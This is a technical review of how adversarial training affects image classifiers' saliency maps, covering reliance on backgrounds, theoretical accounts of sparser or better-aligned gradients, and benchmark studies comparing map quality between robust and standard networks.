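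The kidney maps were at best weak evidence for this practical advantage, which may not be general. On ImageNet photographs with similar kinds of damage, Chen and colleagues found that the robust AlexNet did better than the standard one, but the robust GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 did worse. The medical images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and the researchers did not try standard training with degraded images added, which might have closed some of the gap.

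### Reliance on backgrounds

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that robust networks often depend on the background more than standard networks do, even though the clean maps of robust networks suggest that they attend to the object and ignore its surroundings. They tested twenty robust ResNets, ten trained with ℓ2 budgets and ten with ℓ∞ budgets.

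One test places the object in a photograph on a new background, taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network depends on a fitting background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger drop than the standard networks. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

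In another test, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer to tell land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training images, the bird appeared in its usual habitat. When they put birds in the wrong habitat, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the standard network of the same architecture.

Lower clean accuracy does not seem to explain this. Moayeri and colleagues compared each network's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on two harder sets. Robust and standard networks kept about the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, but the robust networks kept a smaller fraction on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. The unusual positions could explain some of that difference, but the two tests with swapped backgrounds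 do not have this problem.

Their explanation is that an extra source of evidence can make an attack harder. Suppose a classifier gives one feature of the object a weight of 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the score by ε. If three background features carry the same signal and the classifier instead gives all four features a weight of 1/4, the score on clean images is unchanged, but the attacker has to spread the budget over four features and can move the score by only ε/2. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change all four by ε at once and still move the score by ε, so the background gives no protection unless its features are larger in scale than the object's. This fits the weaker and less consistent results for ℓ∞ networks.

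Moayeri and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 images that they had tinted so that a slight red or green shift partly predicted the class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images kept the same tint. A feature unrelated to the object can therefore add robustness, which is a direct counterexample to the idea that networks become robust by learning what people would consider the right features.

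A network can depend on the background even when its gradient map is dark there, because the map shows the effect of changing one pixel slightly, while a new background changes tens of thousands of pixels by a lot. Suppose the outline of an object covers 1,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.2 each, and the background covers 30,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.01 each. The background is a twentieth as bright as the outline on the map, so it looks black. But its gradients add up to 300 and the outline's to 200, so a small coordinated change to the whole background could move the score further than an equally small change to the whole outline. The map would mislead a viewer about what the network relies on, even though it would be correct at every pixel.

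## Why adversarial training changes the input gradient

Robust networks' gradient maps may look cleaner partly because adversarial training directly affects the input gradient, whatever features the networks learn. This effect can be derived exactly for a linear classifier, but deep networks have only several partial explanations, which concern different properties of the maps.

### The penalty inside an ℓ∞ attack

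Take a linear classifier with weights *w* and bias *b*, whose score for an image *x* is *w·x + b*. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the classifier is right when *y* times the score is positive. The worst ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight, which costs the classifier a total of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, where the loss under attack becomes

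$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1-y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big)$$

With ε = 0 this is the ordinary loss. With a positive ε, the classifier has to overcome a handicap that grows with ‖w‖₁.

Adversarial training favours sparse weights in a linear classifier. Weights of (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same Euclidean length, 5, but their ℓ1 norms are 7 and 5. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 therefore reduces the classifier's margin by 0.7 for (3, 4) and 0.5 for (5, 0). If both do equally well on clean data, adversarial training favours (5, 0). A linear classifier's input gradient is its list of weights, so the saliency map for (5, 0) has one bright pixel and one black one.

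An ℓ2 attack creates no such preference. The most damaging perturbation is parallel to the weight vector, so the penalty is ε times the vector's Euclidean length, or 0.5 in both cases. In general, the penalty uses the *dual* of the attack's norm, which is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack.

The adversarial penalty resembles ℓ1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But weight decay always penalizes large weights, while the adversarial penalty is applied inside the loss and fades once the classifier is confident enough to be correct despite it. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained an MNIST network against attacks with ε = 0.25. When they used ℓ1 weight decay instead, a penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept error on the training images above 5%, and smaller penalties brought no benefit. They also found, four years before Tsipras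 and colleagues published their maps, that adversarial training made the network's weights "significantly more localized and interpretable".

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses how individual training steps change the weights. It defines a feature's strength *a* as the average of the feature times the label, after centring the data. The analysis assumes that the feature's weight has the right sign and that the feature is independent of the others for any given label. On average, one step of ℓ∞ adversarial training then moves the weight away from zero by at most an amount proportional to *a* − ε. When *a* is below ε, this bound is negative, so the weight shrinks on average.

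This explains what happens with the invented data of Tsipras and colleagues. The weak features' strength of 0.03 is below the attacker's budget ε of 0.06, so adversarial training shrinks their weights. The strong feature's strength of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 is well above the budget, so its weight can grow. Under standard training ε is zero, so the weak features' weights can grow too.

Chalasani and colleagues tested whether deep networks behave the same way by measuring sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. They compared adversarial training with standard training plus an ℓ1 weight penalty, at settings where the two methods' accuracies were within 1.3 percentage points. The table gives the average rise in the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps, relative to standard training without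 the penalty.

| Data | Classifier | Adversarial training | ℓ1 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase (e-mails) | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |

For logistic regression, the weight penalty does about as well as adversarial training, as the derivation suggests, but it hardly helps deep networks. This is probably because a deep network's gradient combines the weights of many layers and varies from image to image, so small weights do not guarantee a sparse gradient. Adversarial training acts on the gradient more directly.

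Adversarial training also makes plain gradient maps sparser, but the size of the effect varies widely. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that it raised the maps' average Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The perturbation budget was about 25/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on ImageNette, which may explain much of the gap.

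The sparser maps were more stable by one measure but less stable by another. For one-layer classifiers, Chalasani and colleagues had proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training is equivalent to standard training with a penalty on unstable Integrated Gradients maps. In the deep networks of Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training made the maps change less when random noise was added to the image. But the maps changed more relative to the change in the network's scores, and a measure of this instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Part of that rise may come from dividing by a smaller number, since a robust network's scores change less for a given change in the image.

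### Alignment between the gradient and the image

Sparsity does not explain why a robust network's map should look like the object in the photograph. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed an explanation based on how closely the gradient matches the image. Write Ψ for the score of the class that the network predicts. They define the alignment at an image *x* as

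$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\lVert\nabla\Psi(x)\rVert}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each pixel by its gradient value and adding up the products, and the double bars give the Euclidean length.

For a two-class linear classifier with no bias, the gradient is *w* and the alignment is |*w·x*|/‖*w*‖. This is also the Euclidean distance from *x* to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the classifier's prediction. So the better such a classifier resists ℓ2 attacks on an image, the more its gradient map resembles that image. For example, if *x* = (3, 4), the alignment and the distance are both 24/5 = 4.8 with weights (4, 3), and both 3 with weights (1, 0). The largest possible value is 5, the length of *x*, which occurs when the weights are proportional to *x*.

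The choice of norm also matters. Against an ℓ∞ attack, the distance to the boundary is |*w·x*|/‖*w*‖₁. For the image (3, 4), weights of (3, 4) copy it and give a distance of 25/7, or about 3.6, while weights of (0, 1) use only the brighter pixel and give 4. Resistance to ℓ2 attacks therefore pulls the map towards a copy of the image, while resistance to ℓ∞ attacks pulls it towards a few strong pixels. A real classifier has to handle many images, so it will not reach either extreme.

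A bias breaks the equality. If the classifier with weights (4, 3) also has a bias of −14, the distance from *x* to the boundary drops from 4.8 to (24 − 14)/5 = 2, but the gradient and the alignment stay the same. Deep networks have biases in every layer. Etmann and colleagues show that for networks with ReLU units, each class score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Psi(x)=\langle x,\nabla_x\Psi(x)\rangle+\sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial\Psi(x)}{\partial b_k}$$

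The alignment reflects only the term that multiplies the image by the gradient. The sum over the biases *b*ₖ also affects the distance to the boundary, but the map does not show it. In networks with more than two classes, the boundary also depends on the difference between the winning score and its closest rival's, but a map usually shows only the gradient of the winning score.

To test the link, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings. To make the networks more robust, they added the squared length of the loss gradient to the loss instead of using adversarial training, and they varied the strength of this penalty. For each network, they then searched for the smallest successful attack on each of 1,000 images.

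On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. The levelling-off began at about the point where the gradient part's share of the difference between the top two scores fell from nearly all to less than half, with the biases making up the rest.

The link was much weaker for single images. On MNIST, images farther from the boundary did have better-aligned gradients. On ImageNet there was no visible correlation in any of the networks, so a clearer map for one photograph than for another gives no indication that the network is harder to fool on it. (A later section asks whether a network with clear maps must be robust.)

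Alignment is defined with an absolute value, so a gradient that looks like the photographic negative scores the same as one that looks like the photograph. On ImageNet, the product of image and gradient had a median of about zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as along it. The rise in median alignment on ImageNet therefore means that these products became more spread out, which is a weaker result than one would expect from the linear case.

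### A theorem for two-layer networks

A deep network has a different gradient at every image, so there is no single ‖w‖₁ for training to penalise. A natural substitute is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient averaged over images. In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues proved that a method closely related to ℓ∞ adversarial training favours a small average for two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

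Their training objective adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One is ε times the average rate at which an attacker can push the network's output towards the wrong label, and the other is weight decay. The theorem describes what happens with more and more data and wider and wider networks, while ε and the weight decay shrink towards zero at matched rates. Some sequence of the trained networks then approaches a classifier *f* with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, *f* has the smallest value of

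$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The integral averages the gradient's ℓ1 norm over the data distribution μ. The other term, the Barron semi-norm, measures how large the weights of a very wide two-layer network must be to produce *f*. The constant α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack budget. For a linear classifier, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which again favors (5, 0) over (3, 4).

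Adversarial training here selects among equally good classifiers. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square, where each label in the central region is random with equal odds. All classifiers perform equally well there, so the data don't favor any boundary direction. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks learned boundaries roughly parallel to the axes, so the gradient depended on one coordinate at a time. With ℓ2 attacks, the boundaries were roughly diagonal and depended on both coordinates.

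Several of the assumptions limit what the theorem implies for real image classifiers:

- The network has a single hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to some deeper networks but have not proved it.
- The objective matches the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues only for certain losses, which do not include the usual cross-entropy loss.
- The budget shrinks to zero, whereas in practice people fix it at a value such as 8/255.
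- Training has to come very close to the best possible value of the objective.
- Every possible input must have a positive probability density. Real photographs are nothing like this, since a camera almost never produces pure static.

Because of these gaps, the experiments carry much of the weight. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at various ℓ∞ budgets, with five random seeds each, and examined public ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Larger budgets gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and a larger share of values below a fixed threshold. That share would rise even if the whole gradient merely shrank, so they also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size:

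$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(v)=\frac{\sqrt d-\lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

where *d* is the number of values in *v*. The vector (5, 0) scores 1 and (3, 4) scores about 0.03, and multiplying either by ten changes nothing. Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both datasets. Networks trained with small budgets already had sparser gradients than standard networks of comparable clean accuracy, so lost accuracy is not the explanation.

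The changes are moderate. In two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the theorem's objective. In the ImageNet networks, most gradient values were close to zero, but very few were exactly zero.

The most informative experiment replaced the ℓ∞ attack with an ℓ2 attack. ResNet-18s trained this way became more robust and the ℓ1 norm of their gradients changed, but their Hoyer sparsity fell as the budget grew. Varying the weight decay in standard training had little effect. As the linear derivation predicts, sparsity seems to come from the shape of the ℓ∞ budget rather than from robustness itself.

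### Gradients as guides to the decision boundary

Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks have recognisable maps too, including the skin-lesion networks of Margeloiu and colleagues. If such training does not make gradients sparser, something else has to make them clearer. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, look for it in the geometry of the decision boundary. ("Normal" is a pun on the mathematical term for a vector perpendicular to a surface.)

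A ReLU network divides the space of images into a huge number of regions and is linear within each one. The gradient at an image gives the weights for that image's region. If the nearest decision boundary crosses the region, those weights describe it. But the boundary often lies in another region, with different weights. The gradient then describes the boundary the network would have if the image's region extended that far.

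The mismatch is small when the gradient changes slowly. Let *x′* be the nearest boundary point and *n* the gradient there. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, then

$$\lVert n-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

This follows directly from the definition of λ. The explanation therefore depends on whether robust training makes λ small enough. Wang and colleagues prove a related result only for a one-layer network whose output is averaged over random noise. For adversarial training, they rely on earlier work and their own measurements.

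One study compared the gradient at each of 1,500 ImageNet photographs with the gradient at the nearest point on the decision boundary that its attacks could find. The average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50. It was 2.25 and 1.61 for networks adversarially trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell from 59.9 for a standard network to 1.23 for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

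These figures probably overstate the effect because they are distances between unscaled maps, and robust networks have smaller gradients. Dividing every gradient by 20 would divide these distances by 20 without changing the direction of any gradient. The angle between the two maps would have been a better measure. On the other hand, the ℓ2-trained network's boundary was almost five times as far from the photographs as the standard network's, which makes a close match harder to achieve.

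Wang and colleagues also report a result that counts against the simplest version of their explanation, which is that maps are clear because they describe the real boundary. If that were so, the gradient at the nearest boundary point should give a clear map even for a standard network, but it scored about the same as the ordinary gradient on four measures of how well a map picks out the labelled object. Adding up gradients along the path from the boundary to the image worked better, and they conclude that one piece of boundary is too little to explain a classification. This is plausible, but it means that a good match to the nearest boundary is not enough to make a map clear.

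Nor does their analysis cover Grad-CAM.

### Sensitivity to implausible changes

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) start by observing that photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns. They treat this part as a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small step along the surface turns one plausible image into another, for example by tilting a dog's head slightly, whereas a step off it adds something no photograph would contain, such as static.

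The gradient at an image splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. For small random noise *u*, with *u*ₒff the part of the noise that points off the surface, Srinivas and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\approx\frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

The left side is the share of the network's sensitivity that goes to implausible changes, and the right side is the share of the gradient that points off the surface. Suppose the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 4 off it. The off-surface share is 4²/(3² + 4²) = 16/25, or 64%, and the map is mostly noise. If training cuts the off-surface part to 1 and the other part stays at 3, the share falls to 1/10, and the map mostly shows a plausible change to the image.

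The equation is nearly a restatement, since the gradient determines how a network responds to small changes. The substantive claim is that robust training reduces the off-surface part of the gradient much more than the part along the surface, even though the training objective doesn't refer to the surface. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this happens because reducing the off-surface part raises the loss less. A network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart, so reducing that sensitivity raises the loss. Sensitivity off the surface doesn't improve accuracy on real images, so training can reduce it without lowering that accuracy. They have not proved this for deep networks.

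Their experiments fit the argument well. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, random noise or ℓ2 adversarial training, varying the strength of each, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them). As the robustness term grew, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

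To score the maps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare each gradient with the direction that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, estimated would make the image more probable. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Margeloiu and colleagues' skin-lesion maps, judged by eye, also looked best at intermediate budgets.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model is an imperfect reference. The features that make a picture more typical of a dog can differ from those that distinguish a dog from a cat, and only the distinguishing features matter for classification.

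They also argue that a good map should leave out some parts of a plausible image. They call the parts that carry class information the *signal* and the rest the *distractor*, and prove that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor. In one test, they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. A standard network resisted noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

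Whether part of an image counts as signal depends only on whether it predicts the label, so grass is signal if cows usually stand on it. Srinivas and colleagues note that with many diverse classes there may be no distractor, because the background is informative too. Their explanation is therefore compatible with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that robust networks often rely on backgrounds more than standard networks do.

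### Sparse maps as evidence of human-like features

These explanations are largely compatible because they address different properties of a "cleaner" map. The ℓ1 penalty explains why a map has few bright pixels, but it applies only to training against ℓ∞ attacks. Alignment and off-manifold robustness explain why a map resembles the image or a plausible change to it, and they also apply to ℓ2 training and gradient penalties. The boundary account concerns how well the gradient at an image indicates what would change the network's answer, which is closer to faithfulness than to appearance.

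Lunk and colleagues assume that every possible input has some probability density, which conflicts with Srinivas and colleagues' assumption that the data lie on a thin surface. The thin surface is a much better approximation for photographs. This does not undermine the ℓ1 penalty itself, which needs no such assumption in the linear case, but it is a reason to trust the experiments with ResNets more than the theorem for photographs.

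The ℓ1 result matters most when researchers use saliency maps to infer which features a network uses, as Zhang and Zhu do when they infer a reliance on shape from sparse, contour-like maps. If ℓ∞ training makes maps sparse whatever features a network uses, then a sparse map isn't good evidence of human-like features, because it would be about as likely with strange ones.

There are signs of this. Adversarial training produced its largest gain in sparsity, 0.17, in the spam classifier of Chalasani and colleagues, which doesn't process images and has only one layer of weights. It also produced sparse gradients in the square with coin-flip labels, where there was nothing to learn. Lunk and colleagues also plotted the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores for a photograph of a hummingbird. The standard network's maps were noise, but the robust networks' maps were sparse and structured,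 though the photograph contained neither object. A clean map is therefore not a reliable sign that the network has found good evidence for the class.

A map can also look right to people without being sparse. In CIFAR-10 experiments with ℓ2 adversarial training, Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients moved closer to the diffusion model's, while Lunk and colleagues found that Hoyer sparsity stayed flat or fell. Having few bright pixels and showing a recognisable object are separate outcomes, so a figure that does both should not count as two signs of the same thing.

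More direct measurements suggest that robust networks remain far from human perception. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class. If this set has more dimensions than the human concept, it includes vast numbers of images that no person would put in the class. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as the dimension fell, but even highly robust networks were "exponentially misaligned" with people. The most robust networks approached the dimension of human concepts only for their lowest-dimensional classes.

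The maps still carry some information, because the penalty pushes a network to use few pixels but does not determine which ones. In the linear case, the features that survive are those whose link to the label is stronger than the budget, so the position of the bright pixels is informative even when their small number is not. This happened with the fives and sevens of Tsipras and colleagues. But a strong link to the label may not be one that a person would use. In the tinted CIFAR-10 images of Moayeri and colleagues, it was a slight shift towards red or green.

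## Scores against labelled objects and judgements by people

Scoring thousands of maps by a fixed rule avoids relying on a few hand-picked examples judged by eye. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) did this for 12 networks and nine kinds of map. They found that robust networks get better scores with some kinds of map but not others, and that two popular scores mostly reflect how confident a network is.

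### A benchmark of 12 networks

Nourelahi and colleagues used five convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet, each in a standard and a robust version, and two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses clean and attacked images together. The AdvProp networks classify about 77% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, slightly more than the standard ResNet-50 (76.15%) and far more than the robust one (56.25%).

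The nine map methods belong to three families:

- The gradient methods are the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP estimates how much a pixel contributes on average, over many combinations of other pixels being present or absent.
- The CAM methods are CAM and Grad-CAM.
- The perturbation methods alter the image and record how the class score responds. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region that lowers the score when blurred, and Extremal Perturbation runs a similar search at several fixed sizes. LIME blanks out random combinations of patches. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image.

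Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the perturbation methods' settings for each network because these settings affect the maps. Meaningful Perturbation worked best with 10 search steps on all five robust networks and with 400 or 500 on the standard ones. Comparing the networks at the default of 500 would have disadvantaged the robust ones.

The images came from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Nourelahi and colleagues dropped photographs with more than one bounding box (a rectangle a person drew around an object). They also dropped those whose box covers more than half the picture, since almost any map would highlight an object that large. The main results use 2,000 images per architecture that both the standard and the robust version classify correctly. A separate set of 2,000 random images includes some that the networks misclassify.

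They scored each map in four ways:

- The Pointing Game counts a map as correct if its brightest pixel lies inside the bounding box.
- Weakly supervised localisation draws a box around the map's bright region and compares it with the human one. The map is correct if the overlap of the two boxes is more than half of the area they cover together. If both boxes measure 100 × 100 pixels and one lies 30 pixels to the right of the other, the ratio is 7,000/13,000, or 0.54, and the map passes. At 40 pixels the ratio is 0.43, and it fails.
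- Deletion turns pixels grey, 448 at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability as the pixels disappear. A low score is good, because removing important pixels should make the probability collapse.
- Insertion starts from a grey image and restores the pixels in the same order. Here a high score is good.

With gradient maps, the robust networks did significantly better than the standard ones on both localisation scores (the Pointing Game and weakly supervised localisation). With CAM and perturbation maps, the two kinds of network did not differ significantly, and their CAMs looked alike for most images. On the random images, the results were the same for gradient maps and CAMs, but the standard networks did better with perturbation maps.

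The table shows each network's average over eight methods, leaving out CAM because two of the architectures don't support it. Confidence is the average probability that the network gives to its answer.

| Network | Confidence | Pointing Game | Localisation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 0.79 | 77.96% | 43.81% | 0.582 | 0.074 |
| AlexNet, robust | 0.41 | 77.47% | 41.78% | 0.333 | 0.030 |
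| GoogLeNet, standard | 0.78 | 84.59% | 50.90% | 0.632 | 0.073 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.49 | 84.32% | 52.59% | 0.428 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.89 | 80.13% | 46.11% | 0.727 | 0.108 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.56 | 84.63% | 53.27% | 0.496 | 0.057 |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 0.90 | 80.43% | 45.67% | 0.780 | 0.135 |
| DenseNet-161, robust | 0.66 | 84.79% | 52.06% | 0.579 | 0.054 |
| MobileNet-v2, standard | 0.87 | 83.42% | 50.31% | 0.611 | 0.086 |
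| MobileNet-v2, robust | 0.41 | 83.61% | 50.65% | 0.338 | 0.034 |

The robust networks' lead in localisation varies a lot by architecture. It is about seven points for ResNet-50, six for DenseNet-161, under two for GoogLeNet and close to zero for MobileNet, while the robust AlexNet did worse than the standard one. Many of the published side-by-side figures use ResNet-50s, which have the largest gap of the five.

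The AdvProp networks scored 50.1% and 48.1% on localisation, between the standard and robust ResNet-50s. Nourelahi and colleagues measured these networks' accuracy under attack at 69% and 74%, about twice that of the robust ResNet-50. If these figures are right, more robustness does not necessarily bring better localisation, but they are surprisingly high for networks that lose no clean accuracy.

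The choice of method affected the scores more than the choice of training did. Averaged over the standard and robust networks, localisation was 62% for Grad-CAM and 47% for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM was also among the best three methods on every score and took 34 milliseconds per image, compared with about 8 seconds for RISE and 32 seconds for Extremal Perturbation. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore recommend Grad-CAM for both kinds of network.

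### Insertion, Deletion and confidence

In every pair in the table, across all three families of map, the standard network has the better Insertion score and the robust network has the better Deletion score. The pixels that raise a probability when added should largely be the same ones that lower it when removed, so it would be odd if standard networks' maps identified the first set well and the second badly.

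Confidence explains most of it. Write $p_0$ for the class probability on the intact image, and $g(t)$ for the fraction of that probability that remains after a share *t* of the pixels has gone. The Deletion score is then

$$\int_0^1 p_0\,g(t)\,dt = p_0\int_0^1 g(t)\,dt$$

Suppose two networks have identical maps and their probabilities fall in the same proportion, so that *g* is the same for both. If one starts at 0.89 and the other at 0.56, as the standard and robust ResNet-50s do on average, the robust network's Deletion score is 37% lower. By the same calculation, so is its Insertion score. A low score is good for Deletion and bad for Insertion, so the robust network does better on one metric and worse on the other even though the maps are identical.

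Across networks, average confidence and average Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. Insertion and Deletion scores had a correlation of 0.86, so a map that does well on one tends to do badly on the other. For one photograph of a pay phone, the standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet gave similar CAMs, but the standard network's map scored better on Insertion and the robust network's map scored better on Deletion.

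A crude correction is to divide each score in the table by the network's average confidence. For ResNet-50, Insertion becomes 0.82 for the standard network and 0.89 for the robust one, and the robust network also scores higher in the other four pairs. On Deletion, the robust networks still do better in every pair except GoogLeNet's. These results hint that robust networks' maps may be somewhat better at ranking pixels, but a ratio of averages is weak evidence. The correction also doesn't address the fact that a half-grey photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and robust and standard networks may respond to it differently. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs.

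### Landing on the object and relying on it

The Pointing Game and weakly supervised localisation don't have this problem, and they correlate only weakly with Insertion and Deletion. But Nourelahi and colleagues point out that both assume the network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. If a network recognises ships mainly by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores zero. A map unrelated to the network can also score well, because objects tend to be near the middle of a photograph. On the full ImageNet set, a plain blob in the centre reaches about 52% on localisation.

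To check the assumption, researchers have to change the object or its surroundings and see how this affects the network's answers. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. They used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, in which paid workers had traced the outline of each object. The researchers kept each network's hidden features fixed and trained a new final layer for the ten classes, which brought every network above 90% accuracy. They then added random noise to only the object or only the background, at seven strengths.

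Write $a_{fg}$ for accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ for accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ for the mean of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so RFS can fairly compare networks that tolerate noise well with networks that don't. If a network scores 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background, its RFS is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. If the scores are 60% and 65%, the RFS is about 0.07, and the network depends on the background almost as much as on the object.

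Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the groups tested, well below that of standard ResNets. Their accuracy also fell more than that of most other networks when the researchers turned the whole background grey. Yet Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the traced objects about equally in all groups. A localisation score would therefore have missed the main difference between these networks, which is how much they depend on the object relative to its surroundings.

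Noise is an imperfect test of reliance. The background usually has more pixels than the object, so the researchers repeated the test with equal total noise and got similar results. The finding also agrees with the background swaps in the later study by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, which do not use noise. That study repeated the noise test on its twenty robust ResNets and found that RFS fell as the training budget rose, whereas the RIVAL10 study had found that the budget made little difference. On a larger set covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks again depended less on the object, but those trained against ℓ∞ attacks did not, so the general conclusion is better supported for ℓ2 training.

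### A study that found differences with every method

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, seem to contradict Nourelahi and colleagues. They report that adversarial training changed the maps "dramatically" with all six methods they tried, including Grad-CAM. They used three architectures and three small ten-class datasets (CIFAR-10, RIVAL10 and STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images). They trained each architecture in four ways, using standard training with two different optimisers and adversarial training with either one-step attacks or PGD.

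One of their measures is the rank correlation between two networks' maps of the same image, computed over all pixels. Maps from robust and standard networks were not strongly correlated. This measure is much stricter than checking whether a map highlights the object. Suppose an object fills a tenth of the image, and two maps both rank every object pixel above every background pixel but order the pixels randomly within each group. Both maps locate the object perfectly, but their rank correlation is only 0.27 because most of the ranked pixels are background, where the order is random.

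Maps from two standard networks agreed less with each other than maps from two robust networks did. If two standard networks that differ only in their optimiser produce rather different maps, a weak correlation between the maps of a standard and a robust network doesn't necessarily mean that the two learned different features.

Santos and colleagues' other measure is a signal-to-noise ratio. They traced the objects in 1,200 STL-10 images by hand, then divided the average map value on the object by the average on the background. PGD-trained networks had a higher ratio with every method except guided backpropagation. This ratio can also change while localisation stays the same. If the object averages 1 and the background drops from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio rises from 5 to 50, but the brightest pixel may not move.

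The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Nourelahi and colleagues show that CAMs from the two kinds of network locate objects about equally well, which can be true even if the pixel rankings and background levels differ. The studies also used different networks and images. Nourelahi and colleagues used ImageNet networks and images that both versions classified correctly, while Santos and colleagues used networks trained on far fewer images and deliberately included images on which confidence was below 50%.

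Grad-CAM also differed from the other methods in Santos and colleagues' own results. For the other five methods, maps from different architectures agreed more after adversarial training than after standard training, but Grad-CAM maps did not consistently do so. The signal-to-noise ratio rose significantly with the network's confidence for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image, but not for Grad-CAM.

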